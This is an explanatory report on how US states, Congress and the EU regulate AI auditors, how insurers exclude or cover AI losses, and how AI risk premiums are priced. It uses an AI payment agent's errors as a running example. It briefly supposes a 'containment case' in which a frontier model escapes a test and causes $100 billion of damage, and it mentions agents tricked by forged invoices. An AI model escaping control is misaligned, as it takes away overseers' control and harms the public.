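*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate verification bodies. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff, independence and methods. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing a body for reasons such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. A company may pay market rates to the body that assesses it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each body reports every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

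The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It needs the engineers' knowledge, but their companies could use the groups to try the kind of industry capture that the steel conduit makers attempted.

The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register and pay an annual fee. To register, an auditor mainly has to supply its contact details, qualifications, a description of its services and the procedures it follows. Registration doesn't test the auditor's quality, whereas designation under SB 813 involves a judgement about expertise.

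Registered auditors can't audit their own work, or assign to an audit anyone who had an important role in the audited activity at the company in the past 12 months. They can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to stop auditors from favoring a future employer. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

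An auditor must list any weaknesses in its report, suggest fixes where appropriate, and state what it couldn't examine. The report goes to the company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general.

### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut is running a voluntary pilot. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification bodies, according to the Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). Fathom says these bodies will check AI models against standards for reducing risk and preventing harm, and that certified companies will get "evidentiary support" if someone sues them. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognise other states' certificates.

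| | Illinois | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Auditors; no AI company has to hire one | Companies that volunteer |
| Who licenses | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Who pays for the audit | The developer | The audited company | Typically the certified company |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | Criteria for verification bodies and details of each registered auditor | The evaluation of the pilot |
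| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | An auditor can lose its registration or designation | None for staying out |
| Effect in court | No special effect; existing claims continue | An audit counts as evidence | A certificate helps, but isn't a complete shield |

Virginia may come next. The Transparency Coalition reports that the legislature has told a state commission to study licensing for verification bodies, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

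According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification bodies. These bodies would audit how developers manage risk and report to federal overseers, which is close to what Clark and Hadfield proposed. Developers would probably still choose and pay the bodies. Weil would amend the bill to tie verification to compulsory insurance. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

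If it became law, it could replace much of what Illinois now requires. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state finds the federal rules on audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict.

### What happened to California's shield

The legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August, but without the protection from lawsuits. Weil had written in July that the bill had failed.

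The drafts of the bill recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gave certified developers less and less protection. At first, a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a licensed body had certified its model at the time of the injury. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. The signed law contains neither provision. It makes an audit done to one of the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

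Certified companies therefore get no shield and no presumption. They may gain little from the provision, because courts would probably have admitted a competent audit as evidence anyway. The provision also applies to any audit that follows the standard, including one with poor results, so a victim could use a bad report to show that the company knew about a weakness and didn't fix it.

### Four possible legal effects

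A certificate could have no legal effect, count as evidence of care, create a rebuttable presumption of care, or give complete protection from liability. In the payments case, no certificate would help the wholesaler against its suppliers, because it still owes them the money however careful it was. A certificate could matter if the wholesaler tried to recover its loss from the company that sold it the agent, for example if the seller had promised in the contract to take reasonable care and a verification body had certified the agent.

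If the certificate had no legal effect, the wholesaler would win by proving that a careful seller would have caught the agent's tendency to mix up invoices.

If the certificate counted as evidence, the seller could show it to the judge, and the wholesaler could reply that the evaluator never tried invoices from suppliers with similar names. US courts already treat common industry practice this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

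With a rebuttable presumption, the judge would assume that the seller had been careful until the wholesaler produced evidence to the contrary. Someone who sues for carelessness normally has to prove it anyway, so the presumption matters most when the wholesaler's only evidence is the mistake itself. A court might otherwise infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, but with the presumption the wholesaler could lose. Texas has a similar rule for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. An injured person can rebut that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator.

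Under a full shield, the wholesaler would recover nothing and the seller's liability insurer would pay nothing, even if the wholesaler found emails in which the seller's engineers discussed the fault. The nearest precedent is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety. But the Food and Drug Administration reviews these devices itself, taking an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and manufacturers can't hire a different reviewer.

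### Would a shield make AI safer?

Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting a certificate to protect them in court. A developer can't know today what a jury will consider careful in three years, but with a certificate it would know in advance. Voluntary schemes also need to offer companies a reason to join, since even a limited audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000. Without protection, a company might avoid audits because a list of its weaknesses could later help someone sue it.

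Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad reason to reduce risk with a narrow reason to do whatever earns the shield. Suppose the seller of payment agents expects to owe its customers $2 million a year for wrong payments. It could prevent half of them by delaying payments to new bank accounts, at a cost of $600,000 a year. Without a shield, the delay saves the seller $1 million a year, so it is worth adding. With a full shield, the seller owes nothing either way, so it adds the delay only if the standard requires it. Even a certificate that halved the seller's chance of having to pay would cut the saving to $500,000, which is less than the delay costs.

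Shielding certified companies from liability would do less harm if the standard required every precaution worth taking, but nobody knows enough about AI to write such a standard. Letting companies choose their verification body makes the problem worse, because they can look for the least demanding one.

A shield is also a weak incentive for preventing catastrophes. A company will spend no more to earn it than the protection is worth to the company, including the value it places on certainty. The judgment-proof firm described earlier, worth $10 billion, stood to lose only $10 million a year on average, although the expected harm was $1 billion a year. A shield against that loss could persuade it to spend roughly $10 million on certification and precautions. Compulsory audits can require more than that without offering a reward, which is a good reason to prefer Illinois's approach for frontier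 developers.

Treating certificates as evidence seems the best choice for ordinary products for now. It rewards good audits more than bad ones, because the judge can look at what the evaluator did. A presumption might be reasonable later if someone other than the company picked the verification body. The presumption should cover only the risks and the version that the body tested, and a company that hid something from the body should lose it.

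Limiting the presumption to the certified version would matter greatly in the shared-model case, where a defect in one model harms the customers of 5,000 deployers in the same week. If an update introduced the defect after certification, a presumption that also covered the updated version could weaken thousands of claims, even though nobody had run the certification test on that version.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

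The EU has used licensed private certifiers, called "notified bodies", for decades for products such as medical devices and lifts. National authorities assess and monitor them, and manufacturers generally choose and pay them. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast implant case, was a notified body.

The EU's AI Act extends the system to only some high-risk AI. AI that is part of a product such as a medical device goes through the checks that already apply to that product. Among the other high-risk uses the act lists, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and a company can usually avoid one by fully applying official EU standards. Companies assess their own systems for the remaining uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Frontier models don't need a notified body, since the European Commission supervises their developers directly. An agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices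 probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

If a system meets the official standards, regulators assume it complies with the parts of the act that those standards cover. A company gets this "presumption of conformity" by following the standards, even if it has no certificate. The presumption only concerns compliance with the act, so an injured person can still sue. Under the EU's new product liability rules, courts presume that a product was defective if there is proof that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, but they don't presume that it was safe just because it complied.

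The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The main high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Fines for breaking the EU's rules for high-risk AI can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, about a hundred times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation. The same EU limit applies to notified bodies that break their own obligations. Unlike Illinois and California, the EU requires these bodies to carry liability insurance, unless their national government takes on the liability or does the assessments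 itself.

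## Writing an insurance policy for AI accidents

Most companies that use AI already have several insurance policies, but few of these policies mention AI. After an AI accident, the company and its insurer have to work out how wording meant for burglars, hackers and careless employees applies to software that acts on its own. To avoid disputes over this, some insurers have started to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, and a few sell separate cover for them.

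### The policies companies already have

Suppose that the wholesaler in the payments case, whose AI agent sends $2 million to the wrong people, has five common business policies.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Would it pay the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Other people's injuries and property damage, and some wrongs such as libel | No, because the wholesaler has lost its own money |
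| Professional liability, or "errors and omissions" | Clients' claims over mistakes in the company's services | No, unless a client loses money and sues |
| Cyber | The company's own costs, and its liability to others, after a hack or data breach | Uncertain, because nobody broke in |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | Probably not for an honest mix-up |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers ran the company badly | Only if someone sues the managers over the loss |

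The wholesaler's best hope is the cyber policy, but most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it. The insurer QBE told reporters that its cyber policies still pay when an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident, but an agent that mixes up invoices hasn't caused one.

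The wholesaler would have a better claim if a fraudster had tricked the agent with a forged invoice. Its cyber or crime policy might then pay, although insurers often set a much lower limit for this kind of fraud. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* lists crime policies among those starting to include sweeping AI exclusions, while cyber insurers still seem willing to pay when a deepfake leads to a fraudulent transfer. Whether insurance covers the same $2 million loss could therefore depend on why the agent paid.

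### Silent cover

An insurer provides silent cover when it pays for an AI loss under a policy that never mentions AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Insurers haven't charged for this risk, and they can't easily see how much of it they have or which customers it comes from. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that some underwriters overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk.

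Customers can't rely on silent cover either. Companies learned this from "silent cyber", the cover for hacking losses in policies written before insurers thought much about hacking. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Merck claimed on its property insurance, and insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. A small company might not survive a six-year wait for its money.

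Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a date by which insurers must end silent AI cover. Lloyd's did something similar for cyber. In 2020 it began requiring its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses. A deadline would help customers find out before an accident whether they were covered, but it might also push insurers to exclude AI altogether, since that is the quickest way to be clear.

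### How insurers exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most US general liability policies are based. (It has no connection with ISO, the standards body.) In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

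- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for a company's products and finished work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. The definition clearly includes chatbots, and probably any agent built on a language model.

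These exclusions would make no difference in the payments case, because general liability insurance wouldn't have paid anyway. They matter more for a company whose chatbot libels someone or gives a customer dangerous medical advice.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went much further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. (Fiduciary policies protect people who run employee benefit plans.) Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition closely follows the EU AI Act's but leaves out the references to autonomy and to adapting after deployment. Read literally, it could include a spam filter.

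*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to Lloyd's insurers, set out an absolute exclusion with the same definition. It applies to AI used by "any person or entity", so a company could lose cover because a stranger used AI against it. It specifically excludes claims over promises made by a chatbot or a failure to detect AI-generated content. If Air Canada had bought a professional liability policy with this exclusion, the insurer could have refused to pay Jake Moffatt's claim over the chatbot's false refund rule. The exclusion also removes cover for claims over what a company says about AI, such as a lawsuit by investors who think it exaggerated its AI plans.

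### How far the exclusions have spread

US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Approval only allows an insurer to use a form, and in July even Joe Lam, who helped write the Insurance Services Office's (ISO's) exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) described the standard form's spread in general liability insurance. US businesses have millions of general liability policies, so if each record stands for one policy, 2,369 would be less than a quarter of 1% of the total.

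Exclusions have probably spread further since then. Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) said in November that they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked theirs. But Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing wording instead of excluding AI, although some are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once. The typical company in December 2026 therefore probably still has silent cover, but may lose it at its next renewal.

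Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer that can't exclude a risk it doesn't understand may refuse to insure the customer at all. This is a good argument for allowing exclusions, but a weaker one for making them very broad, because a company that uses AI in most of its work could pay for a policy that covers little of what it does. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a similar complaint from John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh.

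Competition may limit the broadest exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that such exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium.

### What "arising out of" means

An exclusion needs words that link the AI to the loss. Form CG 40 47 excludes coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote a broader version that some insurers use, for claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI. They represent policyholders, so they have an interest in challenging such clauses.

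Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to check the design of a ladder, and the ladder later collapses under a customer. If the chatbot missed the engineer's mistake, both contributed to the accident. If it only tidied up the wording of the engineer's report, it contributed nothing, but an insurer could still argue that the claim "involved" generative AI.

Courts have often read such phrases broadly. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing* (1996), someone assaulted in a building sued its owner for managing it negligently. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault. New York's highest court held that the insurer didn't have to pay, because without the assault there would have been no claim. An insurer could use the same reasoning if the person injured by the ladder sued the manufacturer for failing to test it. Although the claim would be about testing, there might have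 been no claim without the chatbot's mistake.

US courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, and they interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. But the burden of proof gives the manufacturer a reason not to keep records of how it uses AI, since without them the insurer may be unable to prove that a chatbot was involved. Not keeping these records would be bad for safety, because they could help the manufacturer find out why the ladder collapsed.

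Some exclusions also apply to "alleged" use of AI. US liability insurers normally decide whether to pay for a customer's legal defence by reading the victim's complaint, so a company could lose its defence cover because of an allegation that turns out to be false. Victims who want the insurer's money therefore have a reason not to mention AI in their complaints. Insurers could avoid many of these problems by excluding only losses caused mainly by an AI system's output.

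### Policies that cover AI by name

The market for affirmative AI cover is still small. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the consultant Joerg Proeve, calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability policies "immaterial" and describes the main sellers.

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold AI cover since 2018. Its aiSure product works like a warranty and pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level or its outputs are discriminatory. Armilla sells separate AI policies and draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. AIUC tests a system against its own standard, AIUC-1, certifies it, and adds insurance from Beazley. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Testudo uses data on AI lawsuits to assess customers. Corgi adds AI cover to existing cyber, professional, and directors' and officers' policies.

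A policy's payment trigger matters as much as whether the policy mentions AI. Suppose the wholesaler bought a warranty that paid if its agent's accuracy fell below 99.9% in any month. If the agent made 50,000 payments in a month and got 40 wrong, its accuracy would be 99.92%, and the warranty would pay nothing even if those 40 payments totaled $2 million. An AI liability policy wouldn't help either, unless somebody sued. The wholesaler needs a policy that covers its own losses when its agent pays the wrong person.

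Trout and colleagues report that separate AI policies have limits of up to $50 million. That would cover the payments case 25 times over. They say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much, and that today's products are expensive, scarce and often narrow. In a survey they cite, over 90% of business leaders said they needed cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Saying so didn't commit them to a purchase, though, and the tiny market suggests that many haven't found a policy worth buying. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, dedicated cover may become normal if more insurers follow Berkley, since their customers would have to replace the cover they had lost.

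Buyers should be careful about sellers' claims to have measured AI risk. Proeve has seen no public demonstration that any test score predicts the frequency and size of customers' losses. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that current evaluation methods are "not fit for that purpose". Proeve also objects that Armilla and AIUC test the systems they help to insure, so their results aren't independent.

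Weil argues that insurers have good reason to want accurate tests, because an insurer that relies on inaccurate ones will lose money. This is only a partial answer, because Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are coverholders, Lloyd's term for firms that sell policies on behalf of insurers. Coverholders usually earn commission, while the insurers pay the claims, so an insurer such as Beazley has more reason than AIUC to worry about a lenient test. The best evidence for a seller's claims would be several years of loss data, published by someone other than the seller, showing that systems with good scores cost less to insure.

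### What counts as an AI event

A company that buys affirmative cover to fill the gap left by an exclusion needs both policies to define AI in the same way. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated camera system on a production line that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. If the factory's liability policy excluded AI as Berkley defines it, the policy probably wouldn't cover the resulting injuries, because the system makes decisions. A separate policy for generative AI might not cover them either, because the system sorts products and doesn't create content.

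The Insurance Services Office's definition is workable for an exclusion, but it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that answers questions from an agent that moves money. Trout and colleagues suggest separating the two in affirmative policies, because agents can do much more damage before anyone intervenes. For example, an insurer might give the wholesaler a $5 million limit for its customer-service chatbot and a lower limit for its payment agent.

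### Failures in someone else's model

In the shared-model case, where a defect in one model costs 5,000 deployers an average of $200,000 each, an insurer that covers 500 of them owes $100 million. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in an upstream model, one the policyholder gets from another company. The insurer would then owe nothing, and the deployers would have to absorb their losses or try to recover them from the developer.

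This protects the insurer from a loss that it can't yet price, but it removes much of what deployers want to insure. Trout and colleagues count a model's hallucinations among the upstream failures, while sellers advertise cover for them. A policy with both clauses might pay only when the deployer had made the problem worse, for example by setting up the model badly.

The exclusion could even reward carelessness. Suppose the defect makes the model misread dates, and a simple filter would have caught the errors. A deployer that had switched off its filter could argue that its own mistake caused the loss, so the exclusion didn't apply. A deployer whose filter was working, but who suffered a loss from an error no filter could catch, would get nothing because the model alone was at fault.

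The insurer would also need detailed logs to show whether the model or the deployer's settings caused each loss. Trout and colleagues admit that the cause is often impossible to establish without such logs, and that the exclusion would then just move the uncertainty into the claims process.

Setting a lower limit for upstream failures seems better than excluding them. If the insurer paid each deployer no more than $50,000 for such failures, it would owe at most $25 million, which it could plan for. The deployers would get up to a quarter of an average loss, and they could seek more cover from an industry pool or another insurer. The parties would still argue about what caused losses above $50,000, but most deployers would get some money without winning that argument.

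### One event or many

Insurance policies often set a deductible and a limit for each event. They also contain an aggregation clause, which defines when related losses count as one event. After the September 11 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of cover per event and argued that the two plane strikes were two events. The courts counted one event for insurers that had agreed to one form of wording, but a jury counted two for nine other insurers.

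In the shared-model case, whether an insurer gains from grouping losses together depends on who is claiming:

- A small deployer has 400 customers who each lose $500, or $200,000 in total, and a deductible of $10,000 per event. If each customer's loss is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing. If they are all one event, it pays $190,000.
- A large deployer owes its customers $30 million and has a limit of $5 million per event and $20 million per year. If everything is one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If there are many events, it may pay $20 million.
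- The insurer itself owes $100 million to its 500 deployers, and its reinsurer has agreed to pay the part of any event above $20 million. If the defect is one event, the reinsurer pays $80 million. If each deployer's loss is a separate event, the reinsurer pays nothing.

An insurer with vague wording would be tempted to tell the small deployer that the losses came from many events, and to tell the large deployer and the reinsurer that they came from one, but it might lose all three arguments.

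Under the traditional tests, losses count as one event if they happened at about the same time and place. Trout and colleagues think these tests work poorly for digital accidents, and suggest that policies name the factors that make losses related. For instance, a policy could treat all losses from the same defect in the same version of a model as one event. The insurer would need to use the same wording in its reinsurance, or it could owe its customers for one event while its reinsurer counted hundreds. Even with clear wording, someone would have to establish that the losses had the same cause, which may require the developer's help.

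### Conditions on testing and logging

An insurer usually asks questions before it sells a policy, and may make cover depend on the answers. Hopkins suggests asking who checks an AI system's output, what qualifications they have and how the company trains its staff. Trout and colleagues would also ask for test results and logs. They note that a lapsed certificate can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

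A wrong answer on an insurance application can leave a company uninsured. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had falsely said it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The company agreed to cancel the policy. The risk of cancellation encourages companies to answer honestly, but a company that misunderstands a technical question can also lose its coverage.

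Some policy conditions could prevent accidents. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process input from untrusted sources, to read private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. The wholesaler's agent reads invoices from outsiders, sees suppliers' bank details and sends money, so it has all three. An insurer could require a person to approve every payment above $10,000, which would probably have stopped much of the $2 million from being sent.

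A testing condition could also work as a hidden exclusion. Suppose every policy in the shared-model case requires the deployer to retest its system whenever the model changes, and the developer introduces the defect in an unannounced update. All 5,000 deployers would break the condition at once, without doing anything, and their insurers could refuse every claim. A fair condition would give deployers a reasonable time to retest after they learned of an update.

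The insurer should also have to pay if the breach had nothing to do with the loss. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 already has a rule like this for many policy terms. For example, an insurer shouldn't be able to refuse a claim for a loss caused by misread dates because the deployer missed a test for offensive language. Conditions on logging need a similar limit, because a deployer may lose records through no fault of its own.

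### How frontier developers are covered

Frontier developers need far larger policies than their customers, and little about those policies is public. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay 0.3% of the losses in the containment case, where a frontier model escapes from a test and does $100 billion of damage.

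The same newspaper reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims, and had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive has some advantages over keeping money in the bank. It has to follow insurance regulations, it can buy reinsurance, and its funds may survive if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer also keeps its own money at risk, so it has more reason to be careful than if another company paid the claims. But a captive shares the risk with others only if it buys reinsurance. A captive with $2 billion would cover 2% of the damage in the containment case.

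On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the company's own technology. The filing also says that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies list the worst possibilities in such filings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast.

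The filing also describes more ordinary insurance problems. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit, so it could owe more than any policy would pay. Its directors' and officers' insurance is getting more expensive too. A developer can't easily save money on that insurance by accepting an absolute AI exclusion, since almost any lawsuit against its directors would involve AI.

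Anthropic could pay for a lot of damage without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has about $131 billion on hand, more than the damage in the containment case. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Unless the law required Anthropic to reserve money for victims, they would have to compete with its suppliers for payment, and much of the money might be gone by the time a court decided what they were owed.

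## Pricing the risk of an AI system

An insurer normally bases its prices on past claims. If delivery drivers have averaged one accident every ten years, and each accident costs $8,000, the insurer can expect to pay about $800 a year for each driver, and it charges somewhat more. This works because next year's drivers and roads will be much like last year's. AI agents change faster, so an insurer has to rely much more on tests and records of use.

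### Why past claims go out of date

Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in January 2026, and the insurer learns from it in January 2027 and then sells a policy that runs through December. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double about six times between the mistake and the end of the policy, so agents could by then handle tasks about 64 times as long.

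Insurers who rely on old claims may also overestimate how often accidents will happen and underestimate the damage. Public incidents seem to have become rarer per unit of use, but the largest losses are growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has since sued Google, alleging that an AI search feature made false statements about it and cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

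When an AI system causes a familiar kind of harm, insurers can often estimate the cost from past claims. They need new evidence mainly on how often such accidents will happen. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that copies copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. A payment to the wrong supplier costs the same whether a person or an AI system sent it.

Actuaries have a standard way to combine a short claims record with other evidence. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper from the early years of nuclear power, gives the claims record a weight of P/(P + K), where P is the premium earned over 20 years and K is $500 million. After earning $100 million in premiums, insurers would give their claims record a weight of one-sixth and their earlier estimate five-sixths. An AI insurer could use test results as the earlier estimate. But it couldn't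 count 20 years of premiums, because most of the claims would involve systems no longer in use. Its claims record might therefore never get much weight.

### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × correlation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The table applies it to a routine version of the payments case, in which a wholesaler's AI agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier. The figures are invented, and the last row includes expenses as well as profit.

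| Term | Where the insurer gets it | The wholesaler's agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Records of how much the customer uses the system | 200,000 payments a year | |
| Probability | Tests on realistic examples of the job | One failure in 20,000 payments | 10 failures a year |
| Severity | The cost of similar past losses; attempts to make the system do its worst | $25,000 per failure | $250,000 |
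| Sector | How costly mistakes are in that line of business | × 1.2 | $300,000 |
| System features | The safeguards in place | × 0.8 | $240,000 |
| Correlation loading | How many customers one failure could hit | × 1.25 | $300,000 |
| Expenses and profit | The insurer's own accounts | ÷ 0.65 | About $462,000 |

Before the correlation loading, the insurer expects to pay $240,000 in claims, or 52% of the premium. Trout gives 40–60% as the usual target, so the price looks reasonable if the inputs are right.

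The original formula divides only by one minus the profit margin. With a 5% margin, the premium would be about $316,000, which leaves nothing for brokers' commission, testing or claims staff. The formula also has no separate term for the cost of capital, although an insurer could include this in the correlation loading.

The formula also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the test results. In *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) allow for it by splitting each user's expected loss into two parts, one for the system's measured errors and another for what nobody yet understands about its behaviour. The insurer adds the two and multiplies by the number of users. Ge and Zhu would reduce the premium as people learn more about the system and the second part shrinks.

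The formula can also count the same safeguard twice. If the evaluator tested the agent with its filters on, the failure rate of one in 20,000 already reflects the filters. The 0.8 factor should then apply only to safeguards that the test didn't measure, such as an arrangement with the bank to recall wrong payments. Without the 0.8, the wholesaler's premium would be about $577,000. The sector factor has the same problem, because the $25,000 cost per failure is already specific to this business. Nobody has enough claims data to check either factor, so for now they are mostly a matter of judgement.

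Failures that cost $25,000 on average can vary widely in cost. Suppose that one failure in 200 costs $2 million, as in the original payments case, and the rest cost about $15,000 each. The $2 million losses make up 40% of the expected cost, but with ten failures a year, one happens only about once in 20 years, so several years of claims might include none.

The wholesaler shouldn't insure the small failures. It can expect about ten of them every year, and paying an insurer to cover such a predictable cost is poor value. With a deductible of $25,000 per failure, the insurer would pay only for the rare $2 million loss, and the premium would fall to about $182,000 under the same formula.

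### How much testing a failure rate needs

The premium depends heavily on the failure rate. If the agent really failed once in 1,000 payments, the expected loss would be $5 million and the premium about $9.2 million, 20 times as much.

Telling these rates apart takes many tests. If an agent fails with probability p on each payment, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An insurer that sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it can rule out only rates above one in 1,000, and it would need 60,000 such tests to support the rate of one in 20,000 used in the premium.

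An agent that only just meets the target would usually fail this test. With a true error rate of one in 20,000, it would average three mistakes in 60,000 payments and have only a 5% chance of making none. If it made one mistake, the insurer would need about 95,000 tests in total to reach the same conclusion.

An insurer with many customers doesn't have to charge each one for the highest failure rate it can't rule out, because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. If it started by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 tests without a failure its average estimate would be about one in 3,000, which gives a premium of about $3.1 million. If it had already tested similar agents and found them reliable, it could reasonably charge much less. But a new kind of agent from an unknown start-up may be too expensive to insure until someone pays for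 more tests.

Running 60,000 tests on software can be cheap, but someone has to know the right answer to each one. The tests also have to be different enough to count as independent. If an evaluator made 60,000 invoices by changing the names and amounts on 600 templates, and the agent's mistakes depended mostly on the template, the insurer would have little more evidence than 600 tests provide and could rule out only error rates above one in 200. If the insurer wanted 60,000 new tests every quarter to keep up with model updates, the agent would make more test payments than real ones.

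A large test can still mislead if it doesn't resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of the wholesaler's invoices, or 2,000 a year, are unusual, perhaps handwritten or in two currencies, and the agent gets one in 200 of these wrong. That is ten failures a year. If the agent never fails on ordinary invoices, a test that used only those would show no failures, however large it was.

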